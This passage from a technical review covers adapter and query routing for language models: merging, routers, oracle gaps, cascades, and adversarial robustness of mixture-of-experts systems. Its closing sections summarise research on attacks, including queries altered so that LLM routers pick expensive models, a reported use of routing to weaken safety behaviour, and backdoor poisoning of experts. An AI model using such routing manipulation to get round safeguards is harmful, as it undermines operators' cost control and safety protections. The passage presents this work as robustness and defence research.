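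Tuned merging added up to 1.8 points to the new adapter's score, but the gain may not have come from transferred knowledge. When Liu and colleagues replaced the other adapters with random numbers of similar size, the merge still scored 67.2. They suggest that merging acts mainly as regularisation, which reduces overfitting to the 100 examples. Adapters they had trained themselves on related tasks helped more than random ones, but this advantage disappeared as they removed the most relevant adapters. Training a new adapter is therefore a sensible first step for anyone with enough examples to tune a merge.

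### Choosing for a query, a layer or a token

Adapter routers differ in how often they select adapters and in what they measure to do so. PHATGOOSE, from 2024, trains a small gate for each adapter separately, so adding an adapter doesn't require retraining the other gates. Arrow, from the same year, needs no training and scores each adapter by how well a token's vector lines up with a direction taken from that adapter's parameters. SpectR extends Arrow by measuring the size of the update each adapter would make.

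D Souza and colleagues measure the update's direction instead. Their method, LoRAWeaver, scores adapter $a$ in each layer by

$$S_a = \cos\big(B_aA_a\bar h,\ B_aA_a\mu_a\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the query's average token vector and $\mu_a$ is the average over 20 of the adapter's training examples. The score is high if the adapter changes the query in the same direction as it changes text from its own task.

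The 2024 comparison of routers used the 48 adapters and blended three in each case. Its retriever, LoraRetriever, is a text encoder trained to match queries to adapters.

| Router | Makes a choice for | 7B, match available | 7B, match removed | 13B, match available | 13B, match removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoraRetriever | Each query | 52.1 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 47.0 |
| LoRAWeaver | Each query and layer | 50.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
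| SpectR | Each token and layer | 48.2 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 44.2 |

LoRAWeaver benefited from choosing adapters separately in each layer, and its score was lowest when all layers had to share one choice. SpectR's lower scores don't prove that per-token routing is worse, because SpectR also measures something different. When D Souza and colleagues changed their own method to rank adapters by the size of their updates, its score on the 7B model fell from 50.2 to 36.9. Size may be misleading because an adapter that makes large updates to everything will score highly on any query.

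*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) compared three token-based routers, including Arrow and SpectR, with a router that matches whole queries by their text. None of the three was consistently better than the text-matching router, whether the system used one adapter or merged three.

Per-token routing has a clearer advantage when one response needs several skills. *MoLoRA* (2026) gives the example of an illustrated recipe, in which text and image tokens should use different adapters. Molavi and colleagues similarly put a mathematics problem and a reading question in the same prompt. The classifier, which had to pick one adapter for both, scored 61.6% on mathematics and 63.9% on reading. Per-token hard selection scored 59.0% on mathematics and 73.0% on reading, even though its router had not been trained on mixed prompts.

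### Which rule suits which adapters and tasks

The best predictor of which selection rule scores higher is whether the pool contains an adapter for the task and the router can find it. If a fraction $q$ of queries have no matching adapter, the 2024 comparison gives average scores on the 7B model of $51.2 - 8.2q$ for hard selection and $49.8 - 4.2q$ for averaging outputs. Hard selection is better until $q$ reaches 35%. On the 13B model, the two rules score equally at about 4%, so averaging would be better even if only a small share of queries had no matching adapter.

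Hard selection works better on tasks that require a particular output format. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues found that their best blend beat the matching adapter in five of ten task groups, including common-sense questions, factual questions and translation. It did worse on reading comprehension, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on turning structured data into text. They attribute these losses to blending, which they say weakened the format that the matching adapter had learned. In the 2024 comparison, with the matching adapter available, averaging outputs lowered the score on reading questions that need common sense from 69 to 46 for the 7B model, but only from 80 to 78 for the 13B model.

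Weighting adapters by how well they match a query can reduce the need to choose one selection rule for every query. Dhasade and colleagues find the best adapter for each of a set of known tasks in advance, then blend the adapters' outputs according to how similar a new query is to each task. When matching adapters were available, this method achieved 101.2% of the score from always using the matching one. On unfamiliar tasks, it beat LoraRetriever by 5.2 points. Some of that gain may come from better retrieval, since LoraRetriever also chose its adapters differently.

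Duan and colleagues trained FedWeave's adapters and router together, and the top adapter alone scored almost the same as the full blend. Adapters from unrelated groups have had no such joint training, so a developer can't assume that the two rules will perform equally well and should test both on queries with and without a matching adapter.

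## Sending whole queries to whole models, and errors in multi-step systems

A system that picks an unsuitable adapter still has most of the base model's abilities. A query router picks one whole model for each question, so no later layer can correct a bad choice, although a system can check the finished answer and try another model.

Developers use query routing mainly to save money. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B on the same set of test questions. GPT-5 cost $125.60 and averaged 66.0%, while Qwen3-235B cost $6.93 and averaged 55.7%. With a pair like this, sending an easy question to the expensive model only wastes money, but sending a hard one to the cheap model can produce a wrong answer.

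Most query routers estimate each model's chance of answering correctly, then subtract a penalty for its price. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the score of model $m$ as

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\hat p_m - \lambda\,\tilde c_m,$$

where $\hat p_m$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer, $\tilde c_m$ is the model's cost on a common scale, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose one model has an estimated chance of 0.9 and a cost of 1, and another has 0.8 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 0$ the router picks the first. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the scores are 0.52 and 0.63, so it picks the second.

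### From routing accuracy to final accuracy

Let $r$ be the share of queries that the router sends to the right model, $a_1$ the accuracy on those queries and $a_0$ the accuracy on the misrouted ones. The final accuracy is

$$A = r\,a_1 + (1 - r)\,a_0.$$

If a router is right 85% of the time, and accuracy is 90% on correctly routed queries and 50% on misrouted ones, the overall accuracy is $0.765 + 0.075 = 84\%$. If the models are more redundant, so that accuracy on misrouted queries is 80%, the overall accuracy is 88.5%. The same rate of routing errors therefore lowers accuracy by 6 points in the first case and 1.5 in the second, compared with perfect routing.

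The formula also gives the routing accuracy a system needs to be worth building. If a single general model would score 86% in the first case, the router beats it only when $0.5 + 0.4r > 0.86$, so it has to route correctly more than 90% of the time.

"Right" needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, such as a medical question going to the medical model. If it means "a model that answered correctly", then $a_1$ is 1 and $a_0$ is 0 by definition, and the formula is uninformative. The two accuracies can also change with the router, because a better router may misroute only the hardest queries.

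### Routers against simple baselines

RouterBench (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used collection of recorded results, with over 405,000 outcomes. It covers eight datasets and models as old as GPT-3.5 and the first two versions of Claude. RouterEval (2025) covers 12 datasets, but it includes only open models and does not record costs. LLMRouterBench is newer and covers 21 datasets and 33 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

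Li and colleagues tested two groups of models, 20 small ones with about 7 billion parameters each and 13 large ones. The table gives average accuracy over the datasets used for each group. The cost is the total for answering the large models' test questions.

| Rule for choosing the model | Small models | Large models | Cost, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% | $52 |
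| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% | $126 |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% | $133 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% | $126 |
| Oracle route | 91.6% | 85.7% | $23 |

The oracle is so cheap because it uses the least expensive model that answers correctly. The best router closed 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle for small models, and 13% for large ones. In both groups, the best router was a version of Avengers, which sorts training questions into 64 clusters by similarity and answers each new question with the models that did best on the nearest cluster. At a cheaper setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. That saving is somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the setting from 101 candidates by its test results.

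Several routers did worse than the best single model. On the nine datasets where the commercial router OpenRouter had a score, it averaged 49.7%, while GPT-5, which was in its pool, averaged 65.6%.

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers on five benchmarks, including RouterBench, and found that very different designs reached almost the same accuracy. The top five differed by 0.22 points on average, but the best configuration on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the simplest methods, kNN, looks up the most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. It averaged 76.95% across the benchmarks, compared with 77.01% for the leading router.

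Some pairs of routers chose different models on up to 70% of queries, but each router won about as many of those queries as it lost. All the routers tended to choose models that are strong overall, even on questions that only a few models could answer. These questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark and accounted for 53% to 81% of the routing gap.

Lu and colleagues collected about 300,000 labelled questions, 13 times their original training set, and retrained eight routers with a larger text encoder. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. Plain kNN, given the same data and encoder, also scored 69.4%. These results make it unlikely that a shortage of labelled queries is the main cause of a query router's mistakes, at least for routers that see only the question, although an earlier calculation suggested it could explain many of them.

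### How much of the gap is luck

Benchmarks usually record one answer per model and question, and the oracle gets credit if any of those answers is correct. But models sample their words at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* found that labels from a single run become less reliable when someone rewords the question or samples a new answer.

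*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026), first released as "How much of the routing gap is real?", separates two limits. Let $p_{im}$ be the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly. A router that commits to one model can't do better than

$$R_i = \max_m p_{im}.$$

An oracle that looks at one answer from every model finds a correct one with probability

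$$U_i = 1 - \prod_m (1 - p_{im}),$$

if the models' answers are independent. With two models that are each right half the time, $R_i$ is 0.5 and $U_i$ is 0.75. The usual oracle therefore reports a gap of 25 points that no choice of model could close.

The study estimated these quantities by having each of 11 open models answer every question 30 times. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

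| Test | Best fixed model | Best single choice for each question | Any model correct | Part of the gap beyond any single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 of 3.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 of 8.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.1 of 37.4 points |

Chance variation between samples thus explains about 41% of the gap on MATH-500, but only 12% on GSM8K and 14% on GPQA Diamond.

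The remainder may not be recoverable. A model that doesn't understand a four-option question may still choose the same option every time, and that option will be correct on about a quarter of such questions. If 11 models did this independently, at least one would be consistently right on 96% of the questions, but nothing in a question would show which model that would be. Repeated sampling can't detect this kind of luck, which may account for much of the 32-point gap between the best fixed model and the best single choice on GPQA Diamond.

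The study also trained a kNN router on 300 of the MATH-500 questions, tuned it on 100 and tested it on the last 100. The router scored 79.7%, compared with 80.0% for the model that had done best on the training questions. It scored 8.6 points below the usual oracle, but no router that chooses one model per question could have gained 3.3 of those points.

Lu and colleagues checked for luck differently, by sampling ten answers from each model and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving about 93% of the routing gap. This is consistent with the MATH-500 result because the majority rule removes less of the luck. It gives full credit to a model that is right six times in ten, whereas $R_i$ gives it 0.6. The models and questions also differed.

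### How much of the gap is task type

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, asked what the recoverable questions have in common. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, answered 98 questions, each in Korean, English and Hindi (294 in total). The questions covered seven task types, including mathematics, coding and using tools. Lee ran everything twice with randomness turned off as far as the service allowed, and 5.37% of the scores still changed between runs.

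Lee then counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

| Rule for choosing the model | Questions answered correctly, of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle route | 274 |

Choosing by task type recovers 21 of the 29 questions in the gap, or 72%. Seven of the remaining eight are coding questions. Routing with a fixed table that also took price into account gave 262 correct answers for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with Claude Opus 5. Sending all the coding questions to a cheaper model, Grok 4.3, would have given 259 correct answers for $0.51, and the difference of three is smaller than the variation between runs.

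Lee chose and scored the table on the same 294 questions, so its measured accuracy is probably too high. Each task type has only 42 questions, so a model can come out best of the 14 by luck. It is also unclear which single model is best overall, since five models came first under ten reasonable ways of scoring.

LLMRouterBench suggests a much smaller role for task type. Choosing the best model for each dataset, also using the test results, recovers only 22% of the gap for small models and 16% for large ones. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because LLMRouterBench's oracle counts answers that a model got right once by luck. Scoring can't explain all of it, since task type still recovered 61% of the gap when Lee scored the first run alone. Lu and colleagues also found that routers stayed far below the oracle within single domains such as mathematics. Lee's title is therefore accurate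 for one small test but not for query routing in general.

A developer can easily build a table that assigns one model to each task type, so a learned router should have to beat that table on new questions by more than the scores vary between runs. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cautions that a large oracle gap proves that the models complement each other, but not that any rule can tell in advance which one will be right. It also cautions that the failure of the routers tested so far doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

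### The GPT-5 switcher

A routing fault became public news in August 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that switched between them. According to OpenAI's announcement, the router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

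The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on Reddit that the router had been down for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He said OpenAI was also adjusting how the router chose between models and would make it clearer which one was answering. The incident shows that users can notice a routing failure, but OpenAI gave no figures for how many queries went to the wrong model or how much accuracy fell.

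Within a week, ChatGPT let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had stopped automatic switching for the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Users on those plans got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning themselves.

### Errors over many steps

An AI agent may choose a model, a tool or another agent at every step of a task, so it has many chances to choose wrongly. Suppose each step has a routing error with probability $e$, the system catches and repairs a fraction $c$ of these errors, and any error it misses ruins the task. If errors are independent and nothing else goes wrong, a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability

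$$\big(1 - e(1 - c)\big)^n.$$

With a 5% error rate per step and no recovery, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time. If the system catches four errors in five, the rate of missed errors falls to 1% per step and the task succeeds 82% of the time.

| Steps | No errors caught | Four in five caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

To succeed on 90% of 20-step tasks, the system would have to catch about nine errors in ten.

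Real errors tend to cluster, so more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. If half of all tasks have a 10% error rate per step and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but 56% of 20-step tasks succeed without any recovery, compared with 36% if every task had a 5% error rate. Many wrong choices are also harmless. An agent that searches the wrong database and finds nothing can often try another, but one that sends a payment to the wrong account may not be able to undo it.

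#### Choosing the wrong agent

LLMRouterBench measures how the choice of agent affects multi-step work. In τ²-Bench, a model holds customer-service conversations and uses tools to resolve problems. The router picks one model for the whole task, so a bad choice affects every step.

| Choice of model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Oracle route | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 69.5% |
| Avengers-Pro, highest-accuracy setting | 68.1% |
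| GLM-4.6 | 55.5% |
| Random choice | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4% |
| Avengers-Pro, lowest-cost setting | 0.0% |

No router did better than always using GPT-5. The zero in the last row probably comes from a mistake about what one model in the pool could do. GPT-5-Chat couldn't call tools, so it had no recorded cost for these tasks. The lowest-cost setting also had a recorded cost of zero, as we would expect if the router had treated GPT-5-Chat as free and sent it every task.

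These results measure the choice of a model for a whole task, not how often an agent picks the wrong tool at a single step or how often it recovers. The compounding formula requires both of those rates.

#### Confident answers from the wrong specialist

A system is more likely to catch errors that are easy to notice. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that mistakes at the edge of an expert's field are especially hard to notice. Drawing on research about human experts, Mars proposes that experts can do worse than novices on problems that look familiar but have different underlying causes. The familiar features trigger a well-practised method, and the expert doesn't feel the doubt that would prompt a check.

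Mars applies this to AI systems and distinguishes routing failures, in which surface similarity leads the router to the wrong specialist, from coverage failures, in which no suitable specialist exists. In both cases, the predicted result is a fluent, confident answer based on the wrong causes. If an agent made routing errors on 5% of steps, and half of those errors were of this kind and escaped every check while the system caught the rest, a 20-step task would succeed only about 60% of the time.

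The paper is a conceptual account and presents no new experiments. Coverage failures do occur. When researchers removed the matching adapter in the 2024 comparison described earlier, hard selection lost 8 to 10 points. In LLMRouterBench, the router RouteLLM could select only GPT-5 or Qwen3-235B, which each solved about 16% of a set of software-repair problems, while Claude Sonnet 4, which RouteLLM could not select, solved 35%. But neither result tests the paper's central claim, that expertise itself makes the answer worse. Testing it would require comparing a specialist with the general model it came from, on questions that only look as if they belong to the specialist's field. Mars predicts that the specialist would be both less accurate and more confident.

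### Voting, fusion and cascades

A system can also use several models instead of one, which is the counterpart of soft selection for whole models. It can take a vote over their answers, combine the answers into one, or run the models in turn until one gives an acceptable answer.

#### Voting

Suppose three models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. A majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 70%.

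Equal votes can also make a group less accurate than its best model. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. When mistakes are independent, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the model's odds of being right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Here the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the strongest model always outvotes the other two and the accuracy is 90%. As with gate weights, a vote works well only if its weights reflect how reliable the models are, and a dishonest model can exploit weights that don't.

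Voting is also expensive. Running all 13 large models on LLMRouterBench's test questions cost about $685, more than five times as much as GPT-5 alone.

Questions that every model gets wrong limit what routing, voting or cascades can achieve. *CO · FAILURE*, a web page that reports results for 67 models on 330 questions, uses this limit to estimate the possible gain without training a router. An oracle that always picked a model with the right answer, when there was one, would have beaten the best single model by only about 1.2 points, though the questions are too few to rule out a gain of 4.8. For the large models in LLMRouterBench, the oracle's lead was almost 20 points, so the room for improvement depends heavily on the models and questions.

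#### Answer fusion

In answer fusion, a model reads several draft answers and writes a new one. Fusion can exceed the limit for voting because it may combine correct parts of drafts that are each wrong as a whole. LLM-Blender (2023) ranks the drafts by comparing them in pairs, then fuses the best ones.

Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 system, combines drafts from several models over several rounds. Its developers reported that it scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the mix of models with repeated drafts from the single best one and scored 6.6 points higher than the mix on the same test. Some of the benefit of fusion therefore comes from drafting several times, and including weaker models can lower quality more than their variety raises it.

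#### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer and calls a stronger model only if the check fails. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per query, the strong one costs $c_2$, and the cascade escalates a share $u$ of queries, the average cost per query is $c_1 + u\,c_2$, plus the cost of the check. Qwen3-235B costs 5.5% as much as GPT-5, so a cascade of the two costs less than sending every query to GPT-5 if it escalates fewer than 94.5% of queries, ignoring the cost of the check.

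A cascade's accuracy depends on how well it checks answers. Li and colleagues tested FrugalGPT, a cascade that judges answers with a trained scorer, on GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B. It scored 59.7% and cost $59.15. Sending a random 44% of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same on average and scored about 60.2%, so the scorer did no better than random selection. RouteLLM, which chooses between the same two models before either answers, scored 67.7%, compared with 64.7% for a random mix of equal cost.

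Some checks are more informative than FrugalGPT's scorer appears to have been. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) compared ways of predicting when a query needs the stronger model. On GSM8K, sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ in meaning scored 0.872 on one of the paper's targets, while looking up similar past questions scored 0.607. This fits Lu and colleagues' suggestion that routers need to see how a model attempts a question, not only the question itself. But generating several answers uses up part of the cascade's saving, and the result comes from one dataset and one pair of models.

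## Adversarial inputs and corrupted experts

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them by altering an input so that the router chooses badly, or by corrupting an expert and leaving the router alone. Under hard selection, either attack does full damage to some outputs and none to others, while under soft selection it tends to do partial damage to many more.

### Pushing an input past the margin

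Suppose two experts output 10 and 4, and the router scores the first one higher by 1. An attacker changes the input to reduce this lead without changing the experts' outputs.

| Reduction in the lead | Change in output, hard selection | Change in output, soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.10 |

An attack smaller than the margin doesn't change the output of hard selection, but any larger attack moves it all the way to 4. Under soft selection, every attack shifts the output at least slightly, and a strong enough one moves it almost to 4. If 10 is the correct answer, soft selection is also off by 1.61 before any attack.

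Real attacks are harder to analyse because the experts process the altered input too, so a system can fail even if the attack doesn't change the routing.

### Image models that kept their accuracy

In the 2022 study that bounded the slope of soft routing, Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked trained image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the model's error while keeping every change within a fixed limit. Their mixture of experts used 2 of 32 experts for each image patch, in every other layer. It required 12.4 billion operations per image, compared with 8.9 billion for the dense model it was based on and 17.9 billion for a larger dense model of similar accuracy.

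On clean ImageNet images, the mixture had an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 19.3% for the smaller of two dense models. It stayed ahead of the smaller one across a wide range of attack strengths and roughly matched the larger one. The mixture used 39% more compute than the smaller dense model, but the larger dense model used 44% more than the mixture.

The attacks changed many routing decisions. For each patch, the researchers measured the fraction of experts selected before or after the attack that were not selected both times. In the model's first expert layer, this fraction reached about 0.2 under PGD and 0.5 under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Replacing one of a patch's two experts gives a value of 2/3, so if no patch lost both, about 30% of patches had one expert replaced under PGD and about 75% under AutoPGD.

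Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that accuracy held up because experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs there. That fits the tie formula, in which the jump is proportional to the difference between the two experts' outputs. The evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't rerun the attacked images with the original routes. They also tried to overload some experts by attacking the load-balancing loss, but this gave no significant advantage.

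Their theory gives another reason why experts can be less sensitive than a dense model to changes in the input. A linear model's sensitivity is the length of its weight vector. Suppose two groups of inputs lie in perpendicular directions and need weight vectors of length 3 and 4. A single model for both needs a vector of length 5, while neither expert's exceeds 4. With $E$ equally sensitive experts, the single model is $\sqrt{E}$ times as sensitive as each expert. This advantage disappears if the groups overlap. For example, if the second group's inputs are the negatives of the first's but have the same answers, the best single linear model outputs zero for every input, so its sensitivity is zero but its predictions are useless.

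### Attacking the router and the experts separately

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, designed attacks against different parts of an image classifier with four experts. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The model was 92.14% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the table gives its accuracy under attack. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

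| Target of the attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 54.67% | 55.20% |
| Experts | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Whole model | 52.54% | 14.25% |

They concluded that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The last row also shows a problem with the test. The complete model classified the altered images in every case, so an attack on the whole model should do at least as much damage as one designed against the experts. It did far less, so it failed to produce damaging changes that the other attack produced. The model's real accuracy under attack was therefore at most about 3%.

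Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, is the usual defence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it left a top-1 model with 53.74% accuracy under PGD and a top-2 model with 54.65%. Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell suddenly when the router switched to an expert that had stayed vulnerable. When the researchers penalised changes in the output of the next-ranked expert, which the router might switch to, accuracy under attack rose to 69.09% and 70.05%. This gain of about 15 points was much larger than the gain of about 1 point from using a second expert. All four figures come from attacks on the whole model, so they may be too high.

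*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the router was more vulnerable than the experts in video classifiers. In a model that used one of four experts and had already been adversarially trained, a standard attack on the router reduced accuracy to 42.20%, and a stronger one reduced it to 18.13%. The strongest attack on the experts alone reduced it to 28.11%. The routers that Zhang and colleagues tested may therefore have seemed robust partly because the attacks on them were weak.

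Wang and colleagues then trained the router, the vulnerable experts and the whole model in turn to resist attacks. The table shows accuracy on UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos.

| Model and training | Clean | PGD | Attack on router | Attack on router and whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 49.23% | 19.23% | 18.24% | 6.15% |
| Top-1 mixture, each part trained in turn | 54.29% | 36.37% | 51.87% | 33.96% |
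| Dense model, ordinary adversarial training | 54.51% | 24.84% | no router | no router |

Both mixtures used the same hard selection and the same compute, so the gain came from training. With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture did worse than the dense model under PGD, although it needed only 38% as many operations. The new training method used attacks similar to those in the last two columns, which gives it an advantage in those columns. But the mixture trained with it also scored 34.29% under AutoAttack, which wasn't part of its training, compared with 21.43% for the other mixture.

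### Does soft weighting help?

*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added sparse expert layers to ResNets, a common type of image network, and tested them on CIFAR-100. The expert layers gave little or no protection with normal training but did help with adversarial training. In the adversarially trained networks, top-2 selection was more robust than top-1, but using more than two experts added little. Top-2 also runs twice as many experts as top-1, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from blending or from extra computation.

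Some of the experts in these models were more accurate under attack alone than the full mixture was. When the researchers switched off the router and sent every image to one fixed expert, the best experts were about 25% accurate, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary network. This happened in models whose balancing loss failed to spread the work across experts, so a few experts had received most of the adversarial training. A fixed expert also leaves an attacker no router to manipulate. Picking the best expert by its test score somewhat inflates the result, but several experts in the same model beat the full mixture.

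In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) provide the clearest case for soft weighting. They blended nine complete ResNet-18 classifiers, first training one on clean images and eight on attacked ones, then training all nine together with a softmax gate. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with PGD run for 100 steps from three starting points. SoE and ADVMoE are earlier defences with hard routing.

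| Model | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, no defence | 92.35% | 37.07% |
| One ResNet-18, adversarial training | 87.99% | 58.05% |
| ADVMoE | 88.27% | 42.47% |
| SoE | 81.69% | 62.03% |
| Nine experts, soft gate | 91.19% | 64.20% |

The soft-gated system was the most accurate of the defended models on both clean and attacked images. Under a single-step attack at the largest strength tested, its accuracy was 41.24%, compared with 25.74% for SoE. However, it ran nine networks for every image and trained on attacks of varying strength. Meymani and Razavi-Far left testing these features separately to future work. Running their trained experts one at a time would show how much the blending contributes.

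The PGD scores may also be too high. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 37% accuracy here, but undefended ResNet-18 experts kept 3% under Zhang and colleagues' attack, which used the same images and limit on pixel changes.

### A steadier router

*Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025) changes the router itself and uses no adversarial training. It treats the tokens that suit each expert as a cluster. If two clusters have centres a distance $D$ apart, and the tokens and any added noise have a combined standard deviation $\sigma$ along the line between them, a token goes to the wrong expert with probability

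$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 15.9% when $D = 2\sigma$ and 2.3% when $D = 4\sigma$. The Adaptive Clustering router increases the separation by giving more weight to features that vary little within a token's cluster. It identifies the cluster from the expert that processed the token in the previous layer.

The table shows the results for an ImageNet classifier with 16 experts. SPSA is an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

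| Selection and router | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, ordinary | 75.22% | 39.69% | 59.92% |
| Top-1, Adaptive Clustering | 75.39% | 40.66% | 59.97% |
| Top-2, ordinary | 76.10% | 40.85% | 60.57% |
| Top-2, Adaptive Clustering | 76.31% | 43.74% | 63.47% |

The new router made each training step only about 1% slower, so extra compute can't explain the gain of 2.9 points for top-2 under both attacks. The gain for top-1 was at most 1 point. With the ordinary router, moving from top-1 to top-2 added 1.2 points under PGD, but it also added 0.9 on clean images, so adding a second expert gave little protection by itself.

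The formula assumes random noise, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging direction. To test random damage, the researchers replaced 2.5% of the words in a text with a meaningless token. The new router lowered one language model's perplexity by 2.0 on clean text and 2.9 on damaged text. It lowered a Switch Transformer's perplexity by 1.1 on clean text but only 0.5 on damaged text, so it improved that model in general without making it more robust.

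### Attacks on query routers

When a router picks a whole model, an attack can waste money without harming the answer. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) altered queries so that routers sent them to the expensive model. The attack worked on open and commercial routers, even without access to their internals, and it didn't reduce the quality of the answers. Filtering out unnatural-looking text was not an effective defence. According to *RerouteGuard* (2026), researchers have also reported attacks that use routing to weaken a language model's safety behaviour.

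### What a corrupted expert can do

Suppose expert $j$ outputs $f_j + d$ instead of $f_j$. Under soft selection, every output shifts by

$$g_j\,d.$$

Under hard selection, the output shifts by the full $d$ when the router picks expert $j$ and otherwise doesn't change. In the table, seven of the eight experts give the right answer and one is off by 8. Soft selection weights all eight equally, and hard selection picks each equally often.

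| Measure of harm | Soft selection | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 1 | 8 |
| Answers off by more than 0.5 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Answers off by more than 2 | 0% | 12.5% |

As in the two-expert example, the safer rule depends on how the harm from an error grows with its size. These figures assume that the corrupted expert can't affect its own weight. Some adapter routers, such as SpectR, favour adapters with large updates, so a corrupted adapter with larger updates could receive more queries.

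A weighted average of numbers gives no protection against an extreme value. If seven experts output 10 and one outputs 1,000, the average is 133.75. Mixing probabilities is safer. By the earlier log-loss bound, a corrupted expert with weight $g$ can raise the loss by at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-g}.$$

A corrupted expert with a weight of 1/8 can change any token's probability by at most 0.13. It can still change which token is most likely, but only if the top two tokens in the other experts' weighted average differ in probability by less than 1/7.

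#### Medians

The median of the eight outputs above is 10, however extreme the corrupted value is. As long as most experts are sound, the median can't fall outside the range of the sound experts' answers. But a median also discards the output of a lone specialist that happens to be right, so it suits redundant experts better than specialised ones. In the earlier example with outputs of 10, 4 and −6, the median is 4 even if only the first expert is suited to the input. A weighted median doesn't solve this. With weights of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, it returns 10, the same as hard selection, because one expert has more than half of the weight.

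### Routing around corrupted experts

An attacker can corrupt experts by tampering with their training data. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) studies this in graph neural networks, which label each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, partly from its neighbours. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data that later makes the model give a label the attacker chose. In an ordinary mixture of 48 experts, one such attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of the experts. But the router sent fewer than 20% of attacked nodes to experts that could resist it.

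Feng and colleagues trained the experts to rely on different neighbours, then retrained the router on nodes where the experts disagreed unusually strongly, since disagreement may mean that an attack has caused some of them to make errors. The table shows how often three backdoor attacks succeeded on a large citation network. SoftMedian combines information from neighbours rather than experts, and gives less weight to values far from the median. RIGBD is a specialised backdoor defence.

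| Attack | No defence | SoftMedian | RIGBD | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 95.80% | 40.96% | 49.75% | 3.24% |
| UGBA | 99.60% | 53.06% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| DPGBA | 95.92% | 39.59% | 0.74% | 0.02% |

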